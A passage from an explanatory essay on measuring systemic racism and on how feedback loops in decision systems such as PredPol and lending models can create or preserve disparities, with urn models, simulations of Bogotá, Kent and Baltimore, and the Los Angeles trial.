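Systemic discrimination can also come from discrimination happening elsewhere at the same time. In another of their experiments, participants worked for two companies at once, and one of the companies paid members of a randomly chosen group less for the same effort. Members of that group expected this and worked less hard, so they also earned less from the other company, although it paid everyone by the same standard. A researcher could find this link by studying both companies at a single point in time, but not by following only the fair company over time.

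The choice of starting point also affects the answer. Bohren and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses nurses' notes to decide which patients to screen for bowel cancer. Among patients with identical notes, the doctor is slightly more likely to screen Black patients, perhaps because she suspects that the nurses understate their risk. Among patients who told the nurses the same things, white patients are slightly more likely to be screened, because the nurses describe their histories in more serious language. Among patients who have cancer, white patients are much more likely to be screened, because Black patients less often know whether their parents or grandparents had it. All three comparisons are correct, and they differ only in how much of the process they include. If a researcher includes every earlier decision and assumes that the groups began with no differences, total discrimination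 equals the whole gap.

In real institutions, researchers can sometimes measure disparities by using the way cases reach officials. When someone reports suspected child abuse to a hotline in Michigan, a screener decides whether to pass the report to an investigator, who looks into the case and may have the child placed in foster care. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023) studied more than 200,000 allegations in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*. Cases went to screeners and investigators more or less at random, so large differences between officials' decisions were unlikely to come from differences between their cases. Calls about Black children were 55 per cent more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children who faced the same risk of further maltreatment at home. Screeners accounted for up to 19 per cent of this disparity and investigators for the rest.

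The disparity was concentrated among children at risk of further maltreatment. Baron and colleagues suggest that white children may be the ones harmed, because officials leave them in dangerous homes. So even a disparity between children at equal risk doesn't by itself show which group the officials are treating wrongly.

Unlike with the fictitious applicants, the researchers needed to know what happened to these children later, because a child's risk at home shows only in later events. But they didn't need decades of data to see how a disparity passes from one stage to the next.

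For some questions, knowing the order in which things happened may be enough. Cross and Buccola (2024), in *Treatment effects without multicollinearity*, extend the division into direct and systemic parts to separate the effect that runs through education from the effect that runs through income. A survey that interviews each person once can supply the data if the researcher knows which characteristic came first. For example, most people finish school before they earn a salary. The method does not remove the distortion caused by characteristics that the survey left out.

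### Scores for neighbourhoods

Health researchers often measure structural racism as a feature of places instead of tracing it through decisions, and many use a single indicator. Among the breast cancer care studies in the systematic review *Structural racism as a leading cause of racial disparities in breast cancer*, fourteen used residential segregation and eight used redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages in Black neighbourhoods. Only one compared Black and white residents' schooling, political participation, imprisonment and unemployment.

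More recently, researchers have combined several domains into one score. *Developing an Index to Measure Structural Racism* describes this shift and gives the example of a county index by Dougherty and colleagues, which covers education, housing, employment, criminal justice and healthcare. The Structural Racism Effect Index, by Dyer and colleagues, covers nine domains and scores each census tract, a small area the Census Bureau uses for statistics. *Manifestations of Structural Racism and Inequities in Cardiovascular Health Across US Neighborhoods*, which uses this index to study heart health, explains how it is calculated. Researchers put every indicator on a common scale where a higher value always means more disadvantage. They add up the indicators within each domain, rescale the result, and then add up the nine domains. An average tract scores 0, and a tract one standard deviation worse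 than average scores 1.

An index like this can show that bad housing, poor schools and high unemployment occur in the same places, using data from only one period. That helps in deciding where to send help, but it doesn't meet Dean and Thorpe's standard for structural racism, because a sum cannot show whether institutions interact. In one tract, poor housing may have driven teachers away from the schools, while in another, a factory closure may have damaged housing and schools separately. Both tracts could have the same score, although housing affected schooling only in the first. If the indicators measure disadvantage without comparing racial groups, a poor tract whose residents are nearly all white can also score as high as a poor Black one.

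The sociologist Margaret Hicken criticized indices of structural racism more broadly at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Structural Racism and Rigorous Models of Social Inequity* (2022). She said a typical index rests on untested assumptions about how its components work together and captures only a narrow snapshot of the present. In her view, indices may help with particular research questions but are not indicators of structural racism. She wanted researchers to use historical information and models in which institutions affect one another over time.

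*A Multidimensional Approach to Measure Structural Racism* (Adams, Musci and colleagues, 2026), a study of gun violence in New York City, uses latent profile analysis instead of simply adding up the domains. This statistical method sorts places into types with similar combinations of conditions. It can show which disadvantages tend to occur together, but not whether one causes another.

Researchers can detect structural racism at a single date if the term means a pattern of disadvantage across domains. If it means that institutions sustain one another's disparities, indices of that pattern give researchers a reason to look for links between institutions but don't show that those links exist.

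### What a series of measurements leaves open

Records over time would not be enough either. In the model of the gap, inheritance alone and fresh discrimination both gave readings of 100 and then 70. A third reading seems to settle the question, because inheritance alone predicts 49 and fresh discrimination predicts 55. If conditions stay constant, three readings are enough to work out both the share of the gap that carries over and the amount that new discrimination adds:

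share carried over = (third reading − second) / (second reading − first)

amount added = second reading − share carried over × first reading

For the readings 100, 70 and 55, the share is −15 / −30 = 0.5, and the amount added is 70 − 50 = 20. For 100, 70 and 49, the share is 0.7 and the amount added is zero.

This works only if nothing changed between the readings. If something did change, a third reading of 55 also fits inheritance alone. Families might have passed on 70 per cent of the gap in the first period and 79 per cent in the second, perhaps because the government had cut inheritance tax. A third reading of 49 also fits continuing discrimination, if discrimination added 20 in the first period and 14 in the second. A fourth reading would let a researcher check whether the same two numbers still fit. If they didn't, she would know that something had changed but not what. And if each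 survey had a margin of error of 5 units, she could not reliably tell 49 from 55.

Wars, new laws and swings in share prices have greatly changed conditions in the United States since 1860. The longer a series is, the less plausible it is that b, c and u stayed the same throughout.

Outcomes alone also can't show how much of a lasting gap comes from a loop between the gap and the rules, even with more readings, perfect measurements and no changes in the society. The series 100, 90, 81 fits a society where families pass on 90 per cent of the gap and neutral rules add nothing (b = 0.9, c = 0). It fits equally well a society where families pass on 50 per cent and neutral rules add another 40 per cent (b = 0.5, c = 0.4). The readings depend only on the sum of b and c, so the next two would be about 73 and 66 in both societies.

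To tell the two societies apart, a researcher needs information about the rules themselves. Suppose the only neutral rule that adds to the gap is the bank's higher interest rate for borrowers with small deposits, and the bank drops it after the reading of 81. The next reading would be 41 in the society where rules mattered and 73 in the other. Provided nothing else changed at the same time, the researcher could then tell the societies apart by comparing the readings before and after the change, which she could not do with a century of readings under unchanged rules. She might not need to wait for the bank to change its rule, because she could work out from one year's loan records how much extra interest each group pays under it.

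The National Research Council recommended looking for changes of this sort, such as the dates when Southern states desegregated their schools. It also described Moving to Opportunity, an experiment in which a randomly chosen group of volunteer families in public housing received help moving to areas with little poverty. Early results showed that these families had better housing, less exposure to crime and better health than the comparison group. The experiment is good evidence that neighbourhoods affect health. In a feedback loop, a family's health or income would also have to affect where it can live, and moving families at random does not test that.

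Long series also have a more practical weakness: the meaning of an indicator can change. *Developing an Intergenerational Model of Structural Racism Exposure among Women* linked the birth certificates of Black families in South Carolina from 1989 to 2020 and matched them with county conditions to develop a measure that worked for both grandmothers and mothers. The indicators of economic opportunity were significant for the mothers but not for the grandmothers, and the indicators of political participation fitted so poorly that the study dropped them. A rise or fall in a score may therefore reflect a change in what the score measures.

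Segregation statistics can mislead in a similar way. American cities have become less segregated since 1970 by the usual indices. At the workshop recorded by the National Academies, the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva attributed this change to gentrification and argued that Black and white residents of the same neighbourhood can still lead separate lives.

### Does a lasting disparity prove anything?

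Much of this research is open to the objection that a persistent disparity has many possible causes and proves nothing by itself. A National Research Council chapter gives a good example. Black children have about the same vocabulary at six as white children have at five, and about the same at 17 as white children have at 13. The gap grows from one year to four, as one would expect if schools put Black pupils at a disadvantage year after year. But other researchers, using more frequent tests, found that the achievement gap grew during the summer holidays, when schools were closed. The council concluded that schools may not be the main cause, although they may still help to perpetuate the gap. Annual scores alone would have been misleading because they combine the summer with the school year.

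The objection is sound as far as it goes. Grant-Thomas and powell's definition allows for it, but Lawrence and Keleher's does not.

Researchers can reply that they seldom have to rely on the disparity alone. They can compare people who are alike in what matters to the decision, as Baron and her colleagues did with children at equal risk. They can also ask whether a rule serves its purpose. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 decision that established disparate impact in American employment law, the company required a high-school diploma for transfers between departments. Black employees were less likely to have one, partly because of discrimination in schools. As Bohren and colleagues explain, the Supreme Court ruled against the company because a diploma had no bearing on whether someone could do the job. The Court could learn who had diplomas and whether the job required one without following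 anyone's career.

Direct tests can also detect discrimination, without following outcomes over time. The economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent fictitious applications to large American employers and identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants. They set their statistical threshold so that only about one in twenty of the identified companies should be false positives. This shows that u in the model is not zero, but not how much of the gap in pay or employment comes from these companies, or whether the gap would close if they stopped discriminating.

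The objection also applies to rival explanations. The economists Neal and Johnson found that most of the racial gap in wages disappears when people who entered the labour market with the same skills are compared. Reskin's complaint about studies of a single domain applies here, because the result leaves open why skills differed. Discrimination in schools could still have lowered wages by lowering skills. The wage data would look the same whether or not schools discriminated, so finding out why skills differed requires evidence about schools and families.

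Some disagreements would remain even with that evidence. A worker may choose a job with flexible hours, or avoid asking for a raise, because of how she was brought up. Bohren and colleagues say it is still debated whether the resulting pay gap should count as discrimination. Their method lets researchers include or exclude such choices, so two researchers who agree about everything that happened to this worker can still report different amounts of systemic discrimination.

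## How can a system that never sees race create a lasting disparity?

Researchers who study housing or hiring must infer from incomplete records how one decision affects the next. A decision system is easier to follow because its designers chose what data it uses and when it retrains. With a few assumptions about the world around it, we can calculate the effects of its decisions over time.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers on feedback in automated decisions and sorts the loops by what the decision changes.

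| What the decision changes | Name of the loop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Sampling | A college admits few members of a group, and fewer of them apply the next year |
| What people become | Individual | A news site recommends articles that shift its readers' opinions |
| What the system measures about people | Feature | A borrower repays a loan, and her credit score rises |
| Which outcomes enter the training data | ML (machine learning) model | Police record offences only in the areas they patrol |
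| The outcome itself | Outcome | A lender charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes her more likely to default |

A student who studies harder because a college has published its entry requirements is in an individual loop, because she changes what she knows. If she only practises for the entrance test, she is in a feature loop, because she changes what the college measures about her. The workers in Coate and Loury's model are in an individual loop, because they don't learn a skill that employers won't reward. Better data would not remove a disparity caused by an individual loop, because the data may already describe people accurately after earlier decisions have changed them.

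Feedback loops can also reduce bias. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that recommends a video to its users. At first, its records understated one group's interest in the video by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. As the platform recorded who clicked on its recommendations, the error shrank to nearly zero over 50,000 rounds. In another version, users left if they did not get the recommendation, and newcomers tended to belong to whichever group was already larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89.

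A training-data loop exists only if a model's decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. If a hospital tests every patient for a disease, including those its model rates as low-risk, the model's decisions don't affect which test results it later learns from, so retraining alone doesn't create a loop.

### Learning only from the people it selects

Lakkaraju and colleagues named the problem of selective labels in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases him. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that medical researchers had long known a similar problem, called verification bias. Doctors who give the definitive test only to some patients can misjudge how accurate a cheaper test is.

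Selective labels can make a mistake permanent. Suppose 80 per cent of applicants in each of two neighbourhoods would repay a loan, and a bank lends only where it expects at least 70 per cent to repay. If it estimates 90 per cent for one neighbourhood, it lends there, sees more defaults than expected and corrects the estimate. If it estimates 60 per cent for the other, it stops lending there and gets no new repayment records, so it never finds out the estimate was too low.

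The bank is more likely to make this mistake about a neighbourhood with few past loans. If it has made only ten loans there, there is a 12 per cent chance that six or fewer borrowers repaid, which would put its estimate below the threshold. With 100 past loans, the chance of an estimate below the threshold is less than 1 per cent. A bank that served few Black customers in the past tends to have few records from Black neighbourhoods. It can therefore shut out a Black neighbourhood by bad luck, without knowing any applicant's race, and never correct the mistake.

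In *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) propose that lenders deliberately explore by approving some applicants they are unsure about. One version grants a loan whenever the estimate plus its margin of error is above the threshold. An estimate based on six repayments out of ten has a margin of about 30 percentage points, so the bank would lend and learn from the results. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that exploring can be hard to justify legally. Some versions choose among uncertain applicants at random, so two people with the same file could get different decisions.

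Selective labels can also hide a disparity from anyone who tests a system on its own records. Suppose the bank approves 80 of every 100 white applicants who would repay, but only 40 of every 100 such Black applicants. A common measure of fairness, equality of opportunity, compares these two rates. An auditor who calculates them from borrowers' records alone will get 100 per cent for both groups, because everyone in those records got a loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that for this measure and two others, a gap of zero among accepted people does not guarantee a gap of zero among all applicants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on lending algorithms in which tests on approved applicants misrepresented accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

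But selective labels don't always harm the group that people treated worse. If officers search Black drivers on weaker suspicion than white drivers, their searches of Black drivers will find contraband less often, as happened with weapons in the Los Angeles frisks that Reskin cites. A model trained on these searches to predict who carries contraband may rate Black drivers as a lower risk and recommend searching them less. *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) calls this bias reversal. The model can still inherit the officers' bias if developers train it to predict whom officers search, or if they count every unsearched driver as carrying nothing.

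Software that works from counts of recorded crime comes close to meeting the second condition. It treats a street where no officer looked much like a street where an officer looked and found nothing, because neither adds discovered crime to the records.

### PredPol's formula

PredPol's forecasts rest on a model of earthquakes and their aftershocks, in which each crime temporarily raises the chance of another crime nearby. Ensign and colleagues give the formula:

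forecast for an area = μ + the sum, over its past incidents, of θω × e^(−ω × time since the incident)

Here μ is the area's background rate of crime, θ is the number of further incidents that each incident sets off on average, and ω determines how quickly the effect fades. The software estimates all three from recorded incidents.

Suppose, for illustration, that two areas have the same background rate of 0.1 incidents a day, with θ = 0.5 and ω = 0.1. Officers have patrolled only the first area, where they recorded incidents one, three and seven days ago. Those incidents add 0.045, 0.037 and 0.025 to its forecast, which rises to about 0.21. The second area's forecast stays at 0.1, even if just as many crimes happened there.

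The formula doesn't include race, but it also doesn't include how many hours officers spent in each area, so it can't distinguish an area with more crime from one with more patrols.

### Two districts with the same crime rate

Ensign and colleagues replaced PredPol with a simpler model, the Pólya urn, to find out where such a process ends. *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* (Renlund, 2010) traces this model to a 1923 paper by Eggenberger and Pólya, who used it to describe contagious disease.

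In a simple model, an urn holds red and black balls. Each red ball stands for a recorded incident in one of two districts, and each black ball for a recorded incident in the other. Every morning the only police officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If he finds a crime, he adds another ball of the same colour. He records everything honestly, and his chance of finding a crime equals the district's true crime rate. For now, residents report no crimes themselves.

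Suppose the chance of finding a crime is 10 per cent in both districts, and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first crime the officer finds makes the balance two to one, so the district where he found it now gets 67 per cent of patrols. The next recorded crime is therefore more likely to come from that district too. Each later record adds one ball to a larger total, so it changes the split less, and the split eventually settles.

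It need not settle at 50:50. The long-run share of patrols in the first district is a random draw from a Beta distribution, in which the likelihood of a share x is proportional to

x^(a − 1) × (1 − x)^(b − 1)

where a and b are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so there is an 80 per cent chance that one of the districts ends up with more than 60 per cent of patrols. This disparity needs no prejudice at the start and no difference in crime. It comes from luck in the first few patrols, which the system then preserves.

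The larger the starting counts, the more the initial records matter relative to luck. In each row of this table, the first district starts with 60 per cent of the records.

| Starting records (first : second) | Where the first district's long-run share falls, 95 times in 100 |
|---|---|
| 6 : 4 | 30% to 86% |
| 60 : 40 | 50% to 69% |
| 600 : 400 | 57% to 63% |

With ten initial records, the second district has a one in four chance of ending up with more patrols, despite starting behind. With 1,000, the urn will almost certainly stay near 60:40, although the districts have the same amount of crime.

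*Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) states that the share is a martingale, so the average long-run share always equals the starting share. In this case, feedback keeps the initial disparity from closing but doesn't tend to widen it. In the earlier model of the wealth gap, the gap neither grew nor faded only if two separate quantities added up to exactly 1. The urn achieves the same balance because patrols are proportional to records and records to patrols, but it too depends on a coincidence, which is that the crime rates are exactly equal.

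If the first district's long-run share is 60 per cent, the sequence of recorded incidents has the same statistical pattern as it would if 60 per cent of crime really happened there. An analyst with only the list of incidents could not tell the difference. If she also had the patrol log, she could divide incidents by patrols and find about 10 incidents per 100 patrols in each district.

### A difference of one percentage point

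Now suppose the chance of finding a crime is 10 per cent in the first district and 11 per cent in the second, so the first district has 47.6 per cent of the crime. Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn still ends with all patrols in the second district.

At any split, a patrol in the second district produces 10 per cent more records, on average, than a patrol in the first. The second district's share of the records therefore tends to rise, which raises its share of patrols. If x is the first district's share, a result of Renlund's implies that its average change after each patrol is proportional to

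−0.01 × x × (1 − x)

This is negative for every x between 0 and 1. The first district's share has nowhere to settle until it reaches zero.

Suppose the two districts have equal populations, Black residents make up 20 per cent of the first and 80 per cent of the second, and everyone else is white. If patrols matched crime, the average Black resident would live with about 6 per cent more patrolling than the average white resident. If every patrol went to the second district, the average Black resident would live with four times as much patrolling as the average white resident.

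But the urn takes a very long time to get there. A theorem in Pemantle (2007), *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, implies that the ratio of the first district's records to the second's shrinks in proportion to the second district's count raised to the power −1/11. For that ratio to halve, the second district's count must grow to 2^11, or 2,048, times its size. If both districts start with 100 records, the first district's share of patrols falls from a half to a third only after about 2.9 million patrols.

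Patrols concentrate in one area faster when crime rates differ more. Discarding old records also speeds this up, because the total stays small and each new record keeps its influence. Ensign and colleagues simulated this by removing each ball from the urn with a probability of 1 per cent a day. They used estimated crime rates for two areas of Oakland, which differed by about 30 per cent, and within 1,000 days the model was sending all patrols to the area with more crime.

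### Adding the crimes that residents report

Reported incidents enter the records no matter where the officer is. Ensign and colleagues give discovered and reported incidents separate weights that add up to 1. They assume that both residents and the officer report crime in proportion to its true rate.

The first district's long-run share of patrols is then

x = (1 + k)/2 − √( ((1 + k)/2)² − s × k )

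where s is its true share of crime. The number k measures how strongly reports hold the system in place:

k = (weight of reported / weight of discovered) × (sum of the crime rates / second rate minus first)

For rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the last fraction is 21. If both kinds of incident have equal weight, k is 21 and s × k is 10, so x = 11 − √(121 − 10) = 0.464. The first district gets 46.4 per cent of patrols, slightly below its fair share of 47.6 per cent. If discovered incidents have 95 per cent of the weight, k falls to 1.1 and the district's share falls to 29 per cent.

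| Weight of discovered incidents | First district's share of patrols | Patrolling around the average Black resident, relative to the average white resident |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.6% | 1.06 |
| 50% | 46.4% | 1.09 |
| 80% | 43.0% | 1.18 |
| 95% | 29.0% | 1.67 |
| 99% | 9.0% | 2.94 |
| 100% | 0% | 4.00 |

The last column uses the same racial make-up as before. The large errors are near the bottom of the table, where the system relies almost entirely on evidence from its own patrols. A system that gets half its evidence from residents is nearly right.

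The danger therefore depends on the type of crime. Victims of burglary often call the police, but hardly anyone reports their own drug use, so records of drug crime come mostly from officers. In their Oakland study, Lum and Isaac applied the algorithm to drug crime, for which feedback should be especially strong.

The size of the error also depends on how much the districts' crime rates differ. With rates of 10 and 20 per cent and equal weights, the first district has 33.3 per cent of the crime but gets 26.8 per cent of patrols. That shortfall is more than five times as large as with rates of 10 and 11 per cent. Feedback can therefore distort forecasts when crime rates differ, which is when forecasts are most useful to police.

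### When do the starting counts matter?

If crime rates are equal and the system uses only discovered incidents, the starting counts have a permanent effect, because none of the data added to the urn would move it back towards 50:50.

If the districts' crime rates differ, the starting counts no longer determine the urn's final mix, but they can affect patrols for a long time. Suppose the counts from old records are 600 for the first district and 400 for the second, although the second has a slightly higher crime rate, 11 per cent against 10. Ignoring chance, the second district catches up only when its count has grown to 1.5^11 (about 86) times its starting value, which takes about 650,000 patrols. Until then, the district with less crime gets more of the patrols.

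Even a small amount of evidence that doesn't depend on the decision, such as reports from residents, eventually erases the influence of the starting counts. Pemantle describes an urn that gains 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other colour. The share of each colour still always converges to a half, which is not what many people expect.

This convergence may take too long to matter, though. In Pemantle's example, the imbalance halves only after the number of balls has doubled about 500 times, by which point there would be more balls than atoms in the universe. Suppose instead that two districts have equal crime rates and the urn starts with 600 police records from the first and 400 from the second. If reported and discovered incidents have equal weight, the expected split narrows from 60:40 to 55:45 once the total has grown from 1,000 records to about 2,800. If reported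 incidents have only 5 per cent of the weight, the total has to reach about 1.4 million for the same narrowing.

The theorem that the effects of history eventually disappear is true of almost any system that receives some independent evidence, but it is little help in predicting what the system will do during the years people use it. To predict that, we need to know how much of the data is independent of the system's decisions and how fast new records replace old ones.

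### A correction

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some discovered incidents before the system learns from them, and discarding more in the district that gets more patrols. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds the new record only if that ball's colour differs from the colour of the district he patrolled.

Suppose 90 per cent of patrols go to the first of two districts, and a patrol has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in either. Out of 1,000 patrols, 900 go to the first district and find 90 crimes, while 100 go to the second and find 10. If 10 per cent of the first district's records are kept and 90 per cent of the second's, 9 remain from each. The system then receives equal evidence from two districts with equal crime, and the urn moves towards 50:50.

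For rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the same rule produces new records in the ratio 10 to 11, whatever the current split. The urn therefore converges to 47.6 per cent for the area with the lower rate, which is the correct share. A police department could apply the filter to PredPol without access to its internals, because the filter changes only the input data.

This method wastes data. In the example, the system discards 82 of the 100 crimes the officer found. Weighting the incidents instead can keep all 100. If each incident counts in inverse proportion to how often officers patrol its district, the 90 crimes in one district and the 10 in the other have equal total weight. Survey researchers similarly give more weight to people they were less likely to interview.

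When the data include residents' reports, Ensign and colleagues filter only the discovered incidents. They also give full weight to reports from the district the officer didn't visit, to make up for the incidents he could not discover there.

Neither filtering nor weighting can help with a district that officers never visit, since it has no discovered incidents to keep or weight. Both methods also correct only for how often officers patrol a district, not for how they behave there. If officers recorded twice as many offences per patrol in one of two equally law-abiding districts, that district's share of patrols under the corrected urn would settle at two thirds.

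### What the urn leaves out

The urn model has two districts, one officer and one type of crime, and it uses only a count of incidents. Ensign and colleagues expect the same feedback with more districts, but they leave open how different types of crime would interact and how a system with richer data would behave.

Some of their assumptions favor the software. Ensign and colleagues assume that officers and residents record crime at its true rate, although they cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and by type of crime. They warn that the correction might not work without that assumption. They also assume that the officer chooses his district at random, in proportion to the records, so the district with fewer records still gets visits. Departments that use PredPol send officers to the areas with the highest forecasts. If the officer in the urn model always went to the district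 with more records, and only the crimes he discovered counted, he would go to the same district forever, even if it started with 501 records and the other with 499.

The urn model also assumes that patrols have no effect on crime, which probably makes feedback look worse than it is. If patrols deter crime, a heavily patrolled district will produce fewer discoveries per patrol and its lead will shrink. Pagan and colleagues describe a model in which incidents become rarer where inspectors go and more common where they don't. If offenders only move to the other district, the lead shrinks further.

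People can also disagree about how patrols should be divided. Ensign and colleagues assume that a district with 47.6 per cent of the crime should get 47.6 per cent of the patrols. A police chief who wanted to find as many crimes as possible would prefer the runaway outcome, because patrols are more likely to find crime in the second district. If the chance of finding a crime is 10 per cent per patrol in the first district and 11 per cent in the second, 1,000 patrols in the second would find 110 crimes on average, compared with about 105 if patrols were divided in proportion to crime. In the example with segregated districts, finding those five extra crimes would mean four times as much patrolling around the average Black resident as around the average white resident, and whether that is worth it is a value judgement.

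## Do policing algorithms behave this way in simulations and on the street?

The urn model has two districts and one officer, while a city has hundreds of neighbourhoods, many kinds of crime, and officers who may ignore a forecast. Researchers have therefore simulated whole cities, and a few have studied the policing software while police were using it.

### Simulations before 2026

Lum and Isaac's simulation of Oakland is the best known. PredPol objected that the study had tested its algorithm on data the company would not use, since its forecasts use neither drug offences nor arrests. In *Human in the Loop*, Isaac (2018) replied that he and Lum had chosen drug crime because a health survey provided a separate estimate of how common it was. He also cited emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist told the San Francisco police that the company could predict drug crime.

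This dispute affects the racial comparison more than the feedback result. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered critics of the study by pointing out that the algorithm returns to its earlier targets whenever police find extra crime there, even if she and Isaac estimated drug use incorrectly. But her argument still needs evidence that police find enough extra crime for the feedback to be significant.

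PredPol's defence assumes that victims' reports are a sound substitute for arrests. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested this assumption in a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia. A survey of about 10,000 residents had measured how many people in each of 19 districts were victims of crime, and how many of those victims told the police. The share of victims who reported ranged from 13 to 33 per cent across the districts. The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes to match the survey, deleted the unreported ones, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of the remaining data. On each of 189 further days, the model chose 50 hot spots of one square kilometre each, which together covered about 6 per cent of the city.

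In the district of Usaquén, 18 per cent of residents had been victims of crime, the highest share in the city, but only 13 per cent of victims reported it. In Kennedy, 13 per cent of residents had been victims, and 28 per cent of them reported it. For every 100 residents, the police would hear from 2.3 victims in Usaquén and 3.6 in Kennedy, although Usaquén had more crime. On average, the model gave Usaquén a fifth of the hot spots it should have had, and Kennedy about a quarter more than it should have had. A simple moving average of past crimes made similar errors, so the errors were not specific to PredPol's type of model.

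This simulation doesn't model police officers or feedback, but it weakens a reassuring result from the urn model, in which residents' reports keep patrols close to the true split of crime between districts. If residents of one district report a smaller share of crimes than residents of another, their reports will keep patrols close to the wrong split.

Correcting for this is hard even when the reporting rates are known. Akpinar and colleagues divided each forecast by the district's reporting rate, which brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth but often picked the wrong places within a district. In Usaquén, where 13 per cent of crimes are reported, a square kilometre with five crimes has a 50 per cent chance of producing no reports at all, in which case dividing by the reporting rate still gives zero.

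The effect of unequal crime reporting on racial disparities depends on who reports more, and the American evidence is mixed. Akpinar and her co-authors cite a study in which victims reported 44 per cent of assaults when both victim and attacker were Black, compared with 25 to 33 per cent for other racial pairs. Isaac cites national survey data from 1973 to 2005 in which non-white victims were much less likely to report crimes. An algorithm that relies on these reports would send too many patrols to Black neighbourhoods under the first pattern and too few under the second.

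In 2022, Chapman and colleagues examined whether predictive policing software can create hot spots where none exist. They used records from Kent, an English county whose police had tried PredPol, and two invented datasets, one of which scattered crimes at random. In the simulation, police went to the ten areas with the highest forecasts. After 48 days, clearer hot spots had formed in all three datasets, including the random one. Chapman and colleagues attributed this to the model's assumption that each crime makes another one nearby more likely.

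Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*. If police can visit only ten areas, those ten will produce more records even when the model ranks every area equally. Chapman and colleagues also prevented hot spots from forming on the random data just by switching off the feedback, without changing the model. The hot spots probably came from the model, the limited patrols and the feedback acting together, so the dispute is partly about which of them to call the cause.

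### Baltimore: software against ordinary hot-spot policing

Many police departments use hot-spot policing, in which they map recent crimes and patrol the places with the most. Like predictive software, this method relies on records that depend on earlier patrols, so a department that replaced the software with it could still produce the same feedback loop. Semsar and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulation of Baltimore, where police began using predictive software around 2018.

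Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing, starting on 1 January 2019. Each day, an algorithm distributed officers among the city's neighbourhoods. The simulation then determined which of that day's real recorded crimes the officers detected, and added these to the data for the next day's forecast. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times in each of eight settings, which varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes included (all crimes or only aggravated assaults) and reporting by residents (none, or a 40 per cent chance that they reported each crime).

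They compared PredPol's published formula with two maps of crime density that represented hot-spot policing. One map used the past month's records, which is closer to what police usually do. The other used a year or more of records, as PredPol does.

On average over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It came closest to giving Black and white neighbourhoods the same policing relative to their crime in six settings, and the same number of officers in five. The one-year map usually had the largest racial gap, and the one-month map always spread officers least evenly among individual neighbourhoods.

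The trends were less favourable to PredPol. The table shows the number of settings, out of eight, in which each result got worse as the simulation went on.

| What got worse | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenness among neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in police numbers | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of crimes detected | 5 | 6 | 3 |

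PredPol's results also changed fastest on most measures of fairness, except the racial gap in police numbers, which changed fastest under the one-month map in five settings. By the last day, the one-year map was detecting the most crime in six of the eight settings, so PredPol's better averages might not hold in a longer simulation.

Some of the apparent improvements are misleading, because the measure of the racial gap ignored which group had more police. Suppose Black neighbourhoods start with two more officers each than white neighbourhoods, and the difference shifts towards white neighbourhoods by one officer every 100 days. The measured gap goes from 2 to 1 to 0, then back up to 1. Anyone who stopped measuring after 200 days would report equality, although officers were still shifting towards white neighbourhoods at the same rate. In every setting where the racial gap narrowed, police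 were moving towards the group that had started with fewer of them.

When PredPol learned from all types of crime, it shifted police towards white neighbourhoods in most settings, and most of the places it over-policed, such as Mount Vernon and Canton, were white. When it learned only from aggravated assaults, it shifted police towards Black neighbourhoods. Black neighbourhoods still had more police on average in most of the simulations. But feedback sends more police to places that already have many records, regardless of who lives there, so its racial effect depends on which crimes a department feeds into the software.

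Some of the findings follow from how the simulation works. Each officer has a 50 per cent chance of detecting any crime in their neighbourhood, so two officers detect 75 per cent of crimes and four detect 94 per cent. If two neighbourhoods have ten crimes each, putting two officers in each detects a total of 15 crimes on average, while putting all four in one neighbourhood detects about nine. Spreading officers evenly therefore tends to raise the detection rate, which may explain why the settings with more even policing were also more accurate. Racial fairness had no such relationship with accuracy.

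A more serious limitation is that none of the eight settings gave the algorithms a complete record of each day's crimes. The study therefore has no feedback-free run for comparison, and some of the drift may have followed real changes in where crime happened during 2019. Semsar and colleagues stopped at 300 days partly because such changes would make a longer run harder to interpret. They also treated police records as a full count of crime, gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, and assumed that patrols do not deter crime. The study is better evidence that hot-spot policing shares the problem than of how large the problem is in Baltimore.

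### The Los Angeles trial

The main experiment on arrests took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers in each division received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 by 500 feet, and patrolled them when they had time. A random draw decided whether the map showed boxes chosen by PredPol's algorithm or by a police analyst, and the officers didn't know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

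*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on the analysts' days with arrests on the algorithm's days. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to found PredPol. Across the three divisions, police made 5,470 arrests on the analysts' days and 5,325 on the algorithm's days, adjusted for one division's unequal number of days. The racial make-up of those arrested did not differ significantly. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled on the algorithm's days.

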